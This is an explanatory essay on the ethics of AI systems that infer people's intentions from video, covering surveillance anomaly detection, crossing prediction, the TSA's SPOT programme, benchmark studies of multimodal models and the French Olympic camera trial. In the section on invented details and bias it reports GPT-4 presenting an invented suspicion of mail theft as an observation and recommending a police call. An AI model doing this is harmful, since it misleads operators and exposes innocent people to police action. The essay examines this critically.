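# Ethical risks of AI that infers people's intentions from video in surveillance and autonomous driving

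## What it means to infer an intention from video

Intention inference means concluding, from a person's visible posture, movement or surroundings, what that person is about to do or means to do. People do this constantly, for example when they walk through a crowd or drive past a school, and software is now built to do it from video. Security companies sell systems that scan footage from street, shop and station cameras for behaviour that looks abnormal or threatening, and developers of self-driving cars use video to estimate whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Both kinds of system act on conclusions about intentions or future actions, which cameras cannot record, and usually without the consent of the people they analyse.

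The two fields also share much of their technology. Stanley (2019) argued in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, that research on autonomous cars would spill over into surveillance, because a computer that understands video well enough to move among people can also follow much of what happens in front of a security camera.

### Four steps from picture to purpose

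Suppose a camera records a man standing beside a kerb, a few paces from the doorway of a closed shop. Software first has to detect that a region of the image contains a person. It can then classify his action as standing. The next step is to predict what he will do, such as step into the road within a few seconds or turn towards the door. The last step is to attribute a purpose to him, such as waiting for a lift, wanting to cross, or intending to break in.

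*About Time* (Stergiou and Poppe, 2024), a survey of how computers interpret human action, sorts the field's tasks by how much of an action the camera has captured. Recognition works on a complete action, prediction on one still under way, and forecasting on one that has not begun. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Action Anticipation* (2023) reserves the term "anticipation" for this last task. *About Time* also takes from developmental psychology a distinction between an action, its immediate goal, and the intention behind it, meaning the higher-level motive.

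Later footage can settle the first three steps by showing whether the shape was a man, whether he was standing, and whether he stepped off the kerb. The fourth step, what he intended, cannot be settled this way. If he walks away, he may have given up on a burglary or on a taxi, and the images would look the same. If he tries the door, he may own the shop. To find out what he intended, someone could ask him, or a court could weigh other evidence.

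The field's vocabulary tends to obscure this distinction. *What Will I Do Next?* (2017) uses "intention prediction" for guessing which action will follow a movement that looks almost identical whatever comes next. That is the third step, but the term describes the fourth. A related paper, *Predicting Human Intentions from Motion Only* (2016), gives the security example of a person who puts a hand in a pocket and may bring out a wallet or a gun. The next second of video shows which it was, but not what the person means to do with the gun.

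Recent work is more candid about the difficulty. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to help robots understand the people around them. The paper describes intentions as "inherently unobservable" and notes that an action may not faithfully reveal the intention behind it. To make the problem tractable, it assumes that the person on camera is neither deceptive nor pursuing an impossible goal. That assumption is reasonable for a robot watching someone make coffee, but it fails when a shop uses cameras to find thieves who are trying to look like customers.

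Rahimi and colleagues tested their model on IntentQA, where each item has a short video, a question about intention and five possible answers. The model picked the labelled answer 85% of the time, against 78% for people. People therefore disagreed with the labels more than one time in five, and the model's higher score shows only that it matched the labels more often. A language model that saw only the text scored 52%, where guessing would give 20%, so the wording evidently gives away a good deal about the answers. *IntentQA*, a later paper on the test, warns that standard scores may overestimate ability because of biases in the dataset. When Rahimi and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for a free description, their system scored about 19 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. That score can't be compared directly with the 85%, because the measure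 also penalises correct answers that use different words. However, a system interpreting street camera footage would also have no list of options that includes the right answer.

### How the software works

The older method in surveillance is video anomaly detection, in which software flags footage that departs from what it treats as normal. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its usual forms in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection*. In one, engineers train a neural network on ordinary footage until it can reconstruct a clip or predict the next frame. The software then compares the network's output with the recorded footage and treats a large mismatch as an anomaly. This approach is attractive because abnormal events are so rare that collecting and labelling enough examples is expensive, while ordinary footage is plentiful.

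This procedure does not consider purpose. If everyone in the training footage walked past the shop, a man who stops there departs from the norm, whatever his reasons. Other products apply a preset rule instead of learning a norm. Stanley lists "loitering detection" as a common example, which triggers an alert when someone stays inside a marked area longer than a set time. The rule measures only time, but the operator who receives the alert and decides how to respond sees the word "loitering" and is likely to assume a motive. Stanley's objection to the whole approach is that a search for statistical deviations can gradually become a search for deviant people.

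Many systems first reduce the image of a person to a pose skeleton, a stick figure of joint positions, and analyse that instead of the full image. *Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical system. One program draws a box around each person, a second gives each box an identity number so that the system can follow it from frame to frame, and a third extracts the joints. Two more programs use the joints to name actions and to score how anomalous the movement is. The system stores no images, and the researchers prefer skeletons because the software does not recognise faces and the results are, in their words, "gender and racial-neutral".

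The first half of that claim is sound but limited, and the paper reports no test of the second half, which is about results. A stick figure still shows a person's height, gait and way of holding a bad hip, and software trained on usual walks can classify an unusual one as an anomaly. The design also uses the joints to recognise a person again on another camera, so a skeleton without a face can still single someone out. Laws differ on when such information counts as biometric data, which broadly means personal data derived from someone's body or behaviour through technical processing.

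The newer method uses a multimodal model, a general AI model that takes in images or video along with text and answers in text. According to Gao and colleagues, these models turn the scene into concepts that can be put into words and compare them with a written rule. An operator can type a description of what to look for, often with no further training of the model, and can ask for an explanation of each alarm. This method needs far more computing. Gao and colleagues count the explanations as an advantage over older networks. That is true for steps one to three, because an operator can compare "he is lying on the ground" with the picture. The benefit is doubtful for step four. An anomaly score is only a number, but a multimodal model will answer a question about what the man at the kerb wants in a fluent sentence, which the operator cannot check because the purpose it describes cannot be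 checked.

### An alarm and a brake

A security system and a self-driving car can run the same first steps on video of the same person, but the security system then raises an alarm about him, while the car changes its own speed. For that, the car needs only crossing prediction, an estimate of whether a pedestrian will step into the road within the next few seconds. It does not need to infer why he is crossing.

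Mistakes in the two settings also harm different people. If a car wrongly predicts that the man will cross, it brakes unnecessarily. The passengers lose a little time and the driver behind may get a fright, but the man may never notice. If the car wrongly predicts that he will stay put, he may die. In surveillance, a missed event harms the victim of the crime, while a false alarm harms the man, who may face a guard, a search or armed police because of how he stood. Making a car more cautious therefore largely burdens its passengers and other traffic, whereas making a security system more cautious produces more alarms about people who have done nothing.

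An error can also last longer in surveillance than in driving. A car gets new video many times a second and can release the brake once the man turns away. A surveillance alarm goes to an operator and perhaps then to the police, who act on the message and may never see the footage that would correct it.

### Measuring the errors

Four measures describe how well such a system works. Take 1,000 clips, 10 of which contain a real event such as a theft, and an imaginary system that produces these results:

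| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs in the footage, here 10 of 1,000 clips, or 1%. Recall is the share of real events that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal clips that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. More than nine in ten alarms in this example are therefore wrong, even though the false-positive rate is 10%.

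The reason is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

On a test set in which half the clips show a theft, the same system's precision rises to 89%. On footage where one clip in 10,000 shows a theft, fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms are real. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the clips in the table.

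### The American airport programme

The United States used human observers to infer intentions on a large scale before software could do it. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme to find passengers with "mal-intent". By fiscal year 2012 SPOT had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent roughly $900 million on it since 2007. Pairs of officers watched the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds per passenger, and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers whose points passed one threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and casual questioning. If their points passed a second threshold, the officers called in the police.

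In *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little evidence that people can infer deception or intent from behaviour. It examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, which showed that human observers could identify deception from behaviour 54% of the time, about the same as chance or slightly better. GAO also cited a 2008 study for the Defense Department that found no scientific evidence for inferring future behaviour or intent from signs of fear or nervousness. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural indicators were open to interpretation.

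The programme's own figures show low precision. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those referred. The recorded grounds for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency, which are poor proxies for a plan to attack an aircraft. Recall is unknown, because nobody knew how many dangerous passengers had gone unnoticed.

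The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, disputed the audit. Its 2011 validation study had found SPOT between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome counted. GAO replied that the comparison was unsound because officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, and because those selected by SPOT started with more points and so more easily reached the threshold for involving police, which could lead to arrest. The auditors also described a small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour received more follow-up questioning than randomly chosen ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the original result largely to profiling.

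TSA shortened its list of indicators but did little to strengthen the evidence for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all 178 sources that TSA cited and found valid, applicable evidence in three, which left 28 of the 36 indicators without support. TSA ended the stand-alone programme in early fiscal year 2018, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that trained screeners still used the technique, largely alongside dog teams. It also found that supervisors' checklists did not tell them to look for racial profiling. TSA added such checks in October 2019, according to GAO. In a separate programme, Quiet Skies, undercover air marshals watched selected travellers. The homeland security secretary ended it in June 2025 because, The Washington Times (2025) reported, it had failed to stop any terrorist activity.

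SPOT relied on human observers, so its failure does not prove that software must fail. GAO noted early, more promising research on automated systems that combine body movement, voice and brief facial expressions. Software does not tire after hours at a checkpoint, and it applies one threshold to everyone. But consistency helps only if the signs being scored are related to intent, and the auditors found little evidence of that link.

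### Misidentification, privacy and consent

The most obvious ethical problem is that a system may draw the wrong conclusion about someone, and may do so more often for some groups than for others. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on limited public video may perform worse for underrepresented populations, and that misreading vulnerable people is a particular danger in care settings.

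Privacy would remain a problem even if every conclusion were correct. To detect one theft, a system has to analyse everyone who passes, and its operators may keep the results or use them for something else. Stanley also expects a chilling effect, in which people change how they behave in public once they know a machine is evaluating them from second to second.

Consent is even harder to obtain. An airline passenger at least knows that people are inspected at a checkpoint. The man at the kerb may be a bystander, recorded by a camera whose owner or user he has no dealings with. A notice on a lamp post can tell him about a fixed camera, if he reads it, but a passing car records him before he has any practical chance to refuse.

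## Tests of multimodal models as surveillance detectors

In zero-shot detection, a multimodal model looks for events such as fights or thefts without any training on examples of them. Two recent studies tested this on surveillance footage. One asked a model for only a verdict on each clip, while the other asked for a description and based the verdict on it.

### A one or a zero

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on two public collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They cut the footage into clips of one, two or three seconds because a security system has to react quickly. They counted a clip as anomalous if any of its frames was anomalous. They gave the model each clip with a written prompt, and it had to answer 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal.

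The researchers wrote one prompt themselves and used versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to write twelve more, some short and some long. Every prompt came in two versions. The first described an anomaly only in general terms, for example as unusual, unexpected or unsafe behaviour. The second added the types of anomaly that the creators of the footage had labelled, such as fighting and theft.

Yao and colleagues summarise each result in an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

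F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either measure does, so a system can't earn a good score by raising one correct alarm and then staying silent. These are the results for the prompt that did best on each collection:

| Footage | Anomaly types listed? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | No | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
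| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | Yes | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | No | 93% | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | Yes | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

Without the list, the model labelled nearly every clip normal. Its few alarms were almost always correct, but on ShanghaiTech it missed more than 19 of every 20 anomalous clips. With the list, it found twelve times as many anomalous clips, and about one in five of its alarms was false. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but if half the test clips were normal, these figures would mean that the model flagged about 12% of the normal clips with the list and none without it.

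Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the events but needs to be told what to look for. That may be only part of the explanation, because "anomalous" has no fixed meaning and the list also specifies which behaviour each dataset's creators counted as anomalous. The gain was smaller on CHAD, although its images are sharper, and the list slightly lowered recall on three-second clips when used with the researchers' own prompt.

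### The effect of wording

Other changes in wording also affected the results. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant wrote a medium-length prompt and a long one, both asking for the same judgement. On the same three-second ShanghaiTech clips, with the same list attached, the tested model's recall was 53% with the medium prompt and 9% with the long one.

The person who writes the prompt therefore helps decide which strangers the system flags. A man standing at the kerb may trigger an alarm after someone adds "loitering" to the list, then may no longer trigger one after someone rewrites the instructions at greater length. Older systems also contain such choices, in a threshold or a preset time limit, but an auditor can look up a threshold and knows that lowering it means more alarms. Nobody can tell from reading two prompts which one will flag more people. An organisation that uses such a system should test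 it again after each change of wording, as if it were a new system.

The wording of a question can also bias a model's answer. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 doorbell-camera videos. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. The models are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. Gemini never answered yes to the first question, yet it recommended calling the police for about 45% of videos. For videos in which human annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 12% of the time, Gemini 39% and Claude 43%. GPT-4's figure excludes the many cases in which it refused to answer.

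The wording of a question can also keep a system from raising alerts. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked several models about crime, one video frame at a time. When they asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" a given crime, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of 5,909 frames, and none of those answers triggered an alert.

Some developers try to control the problem by adding instructions. *QVAD* (2026) has one model write questions about unclear footage for another to answer, and its prompt forbids questions that would make the second model "hallucinate a crime". This is sensible, but someone has to measure the effect of the added wording.

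What counts as an anomaly depends on the place. Fighting is normal in a boxing gym, for example, as Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*. Their system first collects written descriptions of ordinary activity at one site, then flags new descriptions that resemble none of them. This would work in the gym, but it shares a weakness with older anomaly detection: it would also flag a harmless person who does something new at that site.

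### Fights and privacy filters

In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage system. A multimodal model first describes a clip in at most 40 words. A separate language program, which never receives the video, then scores how strongly the description implies each label, such as "fighting" or "normal", and the system outputs the highest-scoring label. For the first stage, the researchers tested the freely available models Gemma-3, NVILA, Qwen2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA-3. Each has at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Yao and colleagues also tested small models, so neither study's results set a limit for larger ones.

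On UCF-Crime, which contains normal footage and 13 kinds of crime, accident and other incident, the system chose the right label only 27% to 35% of the time, even when the prompt listed the options. The prompt again had a large and erratic effect on false alarms. With VideoLLaMA-3, the system wrongly flagged 81% of normal segments when the prompt asked for an open-ended description, 20% when it listed the labels, and 5% when it also included four worked examples. With Gemma-3, adding the same examples raised the false-positive rate from 22% to 69%.

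The system did much better on RWF-2000, where the only labels are fighting and normal. The researchers also ran these clips through three privacy filters. One blurs the face. Another replaces it with a synthetic face from an image-generating network, and the last replaces the whole body in the same way. Each cell below gives accuracy first and the false-positive rate second, both in per cent:

| Model | No filter | Blurred face | Synthetic face | Synthetic body |
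|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 86.3 / 20.5 | 81.3 / 31.0 | 83.5 / 27.5 | 82.3 / 27.5 |
| NVILA | 82.5 / 14.0 | 80.8 / 16.0 | 80.8 / 19.0 | 73.3 / 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.3 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 33.5 | 81.3 / 26.5 | 75.8 / 35.5 |
| VideoLLaMA-3 | 83.3 / 8.5 | 80.8 / 10.5 | 78.8 / 3.0 | 74.5 / 2.0 |

If filters like these impaired detection only slightly, a city could have automatic alarms and still protect the anonymity of people on its streets. Judged by accuracy alone, the face filters come close to this, lowering it by 1 to 5 percentage points. Synthetic bodies lower accuracy by 4 to 9 points (though the paper's summary puts NVILA's loss at 11). Benschop and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the filter, which draws the same person slightly differently from frame to frame and so makes the movement look inconsistent.

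The false-positive rates are more troubling. Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the fights that the system recognises and the normal clips that it leaves alone, so recall follows from the table:

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate.

Blurring faces left recall at about 93% for Gemma-3 and about 89% for Qwen2.5-VL. Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from the models labelling more normal clips as fights. Gemma-3 flagged one normal clip in five without blurring and nearly one in three with it, so a filter meant to protect bystanders made false alarms about them more likely.

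When the filter replaced whole bodies, VideoLLaMA-3's false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2%, but its recall also fell, from 75% to 51%. The model raised fewer alarms, both correct and false, and missed about half the fights. On UCF-Crime, a privacy filter raised the same model's false-positive rate from 20% to 34%.

Each of these experiments ran only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The larger shifts are enough to reject a general claim that filters protect privacy with little loss of performance. The privacy they offer is also limited. Blurring a person's face leaves their clothes, gait and companions visible, and the system still judges what the person is doing even when a synthetic body replaces their own.

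### Fourteen thousand false alarms

NVILA's false-positive rate of 14% may be less tolerable where fights are rarer than in the test set. Suppose a city runs a similar system with a recall of 80% on 100,000 clips, 10 of which show a fight. These three figures are assumptions, although the recall is close to the 79% that the formula above gives for NVILA. The 14% was measured, but using it here assumes that the rate would be the same on the city's footage.

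The system would then raise 8 true alarms (10 × 0.80) and about 14,000 false ones (99,990 × 0.14), so only about one alarm in 1,750 would be real. If each clip lasts five seconds, 100,000 clips are just under six days of video from a single camera, and the operator would receive about 100 alarms an hour. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one normal clip in 12,500.

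The burden could be lighter in practice, because a working system would merge alarms from neighbouring clips and a model may make fewer mistakes on an empty street than on a crowd. The study by Cavasin and colleagues offers some support for this. It tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each. On 50 normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly reported a crime in only 0.07% of frames on average, while InstructBLIP did so in 42%, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of model.

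Qwen2.5-VL had a low false-alarm rate, but it flagged only 25% of the frames in crime videos that human labelers marked as showing the crime. InstructBLIP flagged 95% of those frames, but also 82% of the frames in which no crime was visible. Searching for many crimes at once produces more false alarms. For Qwen2.5-VL, 1.5% of the questions about a normal video produced at least one false yes, so a system that asks about all 13 crime categories would produce, on average, one false yes for every five normal videos.

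Published precision figures can hide how often alerts would be false where theft is rare. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) reports 89.5% precision for a multimodal model with no training on shoplifting, and argues that such precision means staff can trust the alerts. It also reports 59.3% recall and, in effect, a 7.2% false-positive rate. Those three numbers are consistent only if about half the test clips showed theft. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 0.8% in a shop where one clip in 1,000 shows theft.

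### Newer models

More recent models have had some success at naming events, but it is still unclear how often they raise false alarms. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Cameras*, tested models on 1,000 surveillance videos, 100 for each of ten kinds of anomaly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the right kind for 59% of the videos and GPT-5.6 Luna for 58%, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on surveillance video and camera control, which raised its score from 46% as released to 76%, a larger gain than came from using a newer commercial model.

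Neither commercial model was the strongest available by late 2026, and the strongest would probably score higher. But every test video contained an anomaly, so the test measures whether a model can tell a fire from a fight, but not how often it reports a fight when people are only talking. Until someone tests the strongest models on long stretches of uneventful footage, there is no good reason to assume that they make only one error in 12,500 clips.

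Zhang and colleagues also graded the models' written descriptions, awarding points for the correct place, time of day, people, activities and objects. The two commercial models scored 63 and 62 out of 100, and the specially trained one scored 76. Even that model sometimes described running as walking or overlooked a fall.

### Invented details and bias

A model's description of a video can add details as well as omit them. Jain and colleagues print two answers that GPT-4 gave about the same doorbell frames. When they asked about crime, the model described a person by the door "checking or reading some papers". When they asked about the police, it said the papers looked like "someone else's mail" and recommended a call because of possible mail theft. The human annotators had seen a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. The second answer presents a suspicion as an observation, which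 would mislead an operator who read it without watching the video.

Models may invent such details more often about some groups than others. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who used AI-generated images of crime-related scenes and found that models were more likely to mention violence and invent weapons when captioning images of Black men. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several models by asking whether personality traits applied to people in pictures. Most tended to assign negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin.

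One explanation is the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They found that the collection disproportionately links men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related and negative content. For gender, they also showed that the bias carries over to models. How often words and people appear together in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two well-known models.

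The evidence from real surveillance video is more mixed. Jain and colleagues did not find that the three models recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin. After controlling for the activity and other factors, they did find that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents, although the prompts never mentioned the neighbourhood. In videos with no crime, however, the rates were similar in mostly white and other areas. These models are old, and the other studies used still images, so none of this work gives a false-positive rate by skin tone for a current system monitoring a street. These results are a good reason to measure that rate before using such a system on the public.

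### Explanations as a check on alarms

Written explanations are the best argument for multimodal models in surveillance, because an operator can check them against the clip. The argument is strongest when the system bases its verdict on the text. The score in Mumcu and colleagues' system depends on how far a description differs from descriptions of normal activity, and the second stage of Benschop and colleagues' system uses only the description. An operator who finds a wrong sentence in either system can therefore trace the error to its source.

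Many other systems raise the alarm before generating an explanation. *HiProbe-VAD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the anomaly score from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and then has the model write a description. *Steering and Rectifying Latent Representation Manifolds in Frozen Multi-Modal LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also sends flagged frames back to the model for an explanation after another component has scored them. Even if the text describes the scene correctly, it does not report what triggered the alarm.

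In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) illustrate the gap between explanation and score with a system called Holmes-VAU and a video of a robbery. When they changed the prompt to tell the system to ignore a particular person, the explanation changed, though it still mentioned that person, while the anomaly score stayed nearly the same. This is a single example, but it fits the design of such systems, in which one part produces the score and another the caption. They propose testing the detector itself by removing information about particular people, actions or outcomes from its input and measuring how much the score changes. This could help an auditor who has weeks to run such tests, but it would be too slow for an operator who has to decide within seconds.

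Developers have a reason to separate a model's verdict from its explanation, because the model's hidden states often give better alarms than its own answers. In *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on a collection of violent videos. They measured average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks every abnormal frame above every normal one. The model's own answers scored 0.73, and a simple classifier that used its hidden states scored 0.88. When they adjusted the model so that its verdict and explanation came from one process, it scored 0.83, which was better than its original answers but worse than the classifier.

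A fluent explanation can also hide a wrong conclusion. *O-VAD* (2026), a study of industrial video, compared its own system with Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger general model that often detected the wrong thing but explained it in polished prose. An AI judge scored the larger model's explanations higher. Human experts, who assessed ten videos, marked down explanations of wrong conclusions however well they were written. This is encouraging for human review, but the experts had more time than an operator who handles 100 alarms an hour.

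Explanations therefore help most when they name something visible, rather than a purpose, and the operator can check it against the clip. Even then, dismissing the 14,000 false alarms in the example above would take about 39 hours at ten seconds each. Operators get no explanation for clips the system doesn't flag, so reading explanations can expose false alarms but not missed fights.

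## The French trial of algorithmic cameras at the 2024 Olympics

For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France fixed by law and decree what its algorithmic cameras could look for, whereas anyone who runs a multimodal model can change what it looks for by typing a new sentence. Unlike the laboratory tests, the French trial also produced counts of true and false alarms from real stations and streets.

### A closed list of events

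French towns and transport companies had bought algorithmic camera software before 2023, though its legal basis was doubtful. In 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, concluded that only a specific law could authorise the software for policing. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 authorised a trial until 31 March 2025. The trial covered sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, as well as the areas around these events and the public transport serving them.

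A decree of August 2023 listed the eight events that the software could flag:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving against the common direction of travel
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

None of these events requires inferring intentions. Most describe a position, a direction or a number, which an operator can check against the picture. Abandoned bags and fallen people, which both proved hard to detect, depend more on people's intentions than they seem to. A bag is abandoned only if its owner isn't coming back, and a person who has fallen differs from one who lay down on purpose.

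The law banned facial recognition, any other use of biometric data, and links to other personal data. The software could only draw attention to an event, and no decision about an individual could be based on its output alone. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for at most a month at a time. The interior ministry also chose not to use drones or software that keeps learning while in use. The law required an independent evaluation of the trial. According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the chosen products could not analyse behaviour or emotions.

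Opposition deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, and the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of digital-rights groups, asked the Council to strike down the camera article. The Council upheld the article in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023), partly because of the closed list, the time limit and the ban on biometrics. It added the condition that a prefect must immediately end an authorisation whose grounds no longer hold, although the law said only that the prefect "may" do so.

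These limits had some effect in practice. During the Games, Paris police considered using intrusion detection to catch whoever was damaging fibre-optic cables at night, but doubted that the law allowed it for that purpose. Officers looked through the footage themselves and found that a stone marten was causing the damage. Staff at the transport companies also told the Comité d'évaluation that they would like to detect fights, street vendors or vandalism, or to search for individuals in real time. Any of these uses would have required a new decree or a new law. Berlin has set wider detection aims for its cameras.

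The list restricts what triggers an alarm, but not where someone draws the detection zone or what the operator does next. The committee gives the example of a stadium where the software monitors only one stand, to target a younger or poorer crowd. After a lawful alert, an operator can also follow a person by eye from camera to camera.

### Where the cameras ran

The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the town of Cannes took part in the trial. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. For each camera, staff drew a zone on the image, chose an event to detect and set a threshold. SNCF calls each pairing of a camera with an event an "analysis".

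During the Olympics, SNCF ran 420 analyses on 316 station cameras: 161 for abandoned objects, 109 for intrusion, 100 for crowd movements and 50 for density. RATP analysed up to 300 video streams at a time and changed its selection every two or three days, so over the Games it used 830 cameras in 48 stations. The Paris police used up to about 190 cameras in a single test, though most of their Olympic sites had fewer than ten. Cannes used 17 of its 997 cameras, first at the film festival in May 2024 and later at an awards show, a marathon and a Christmas market.

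The committee reached its total of about 800 cameras by adding up the largest number that each organisation ran at once. By the end of 2024, the trial had covered about 70 places and 30 events. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, put the trial's cost at about €0.9 million.

### True and false alerts

The table gives the counts that the Comité d'évaluation published and the precision calculated from them. RATP's figures cover the Olympics, SNCF's cover 56 days over six events, and the Paris police's cover the Paralympics.

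| Organisation | Event | Alerts | Confirmed | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP | Density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| SNCF | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Paris police | Density | 401 | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Paris police | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 0 | 100% |
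| Paris police | Fire | 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Paris police | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Intrusion and density alerts were usually right, partly because the events they detect were much more common than theft or fighting. People enter forbidden areas throughout the day, and many do so because they work there.

A confirmed alert was not necessarily a useful one. For example, detecting a maintenance worker in a tunnel counted as a correct intrusion alert. RATP passed only 14 of its 2,085 alerts during the Olympics to its security control room, about one in 150. SNCF confirmed 102 abandoned objects in the same weeks, but 81 of them were cleaning or maintenance equipment, so only 21 of its 270 alerts of this kind were useful.

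At most 78% of SNCF's alerts during the Olympics were correct, although the committee put the figure at more than 80%. SNCF confirmed 660 intrusions over all 56 days, and adding the 102 objects and 5 dense crowds from the Olympics gives at most 767 correct alerts out of 989.

The trial started worst in Cannes, where 17 cameras at the film festival raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about 120 an hour, for one municipal police officer per shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required a visit to the scene. Results improved later in the year, after the town chose its cameras better and raised the alarm thresholds. Across all the town's events, officers went to the scene for one alarm and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

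Recall is mostly unknown. To measure it, someone would have had to watch all the footage, or a sample of it, and record what the software missed. The committee asked for such sampling several times, but only some organisations did it, and only occasionally. The committee would also have liked staff to leave a bag on a platform or walk into a closed area on purpose, to see whether the software raised an alert. Without these tests, a small number of false alarms may just reflect a high threshold. RATP set its crowd-movement detector to react only to very fast crowds, and the detector raised no alerts during the Olympics.

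### Why some events were easier to detect

To detect an intrusion, the software has to find a person in the image and check whether their outline overlaps a drawn zone. To detect someone walking the wrong way, it also has to determine their direction of movement, and to measure density, it has to count people. A single image or a few seconds of video contain almost all the information these tasks require. Most errors were visual. A passenger on a platform could seem to be on the track because their head and shoulders covered the rails in the flat picture. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, moving branches, animals and insects set off alarms.

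An abandoned object is harder to detect because the software has to establish that nobody is looking after it. It may miss an owner who is just outside the picture, or sitting down in clothes the colour of the floor. The law also makes the software less accurate by forbidding it to recognise the person who put the bag down, so if a stranger stops beside the bag, the software may treat the stranger as its owner. SNCF and RATP had worked on a European project, Prevent, that matched bags to owners by features such as the colour of their clothes, but the 2023 law did not allow this method either.

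Many false alarms had simpler causes. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts about objects during the Olympics, 94 were caused by station furniture and 35 by reflections, puddles or light. More seriously, the Comité d'évaluation reports that the software sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, especially homeless people, for abandoned objects. People who spend the day on a station floor are far more exposed to this error than travellers passing through.

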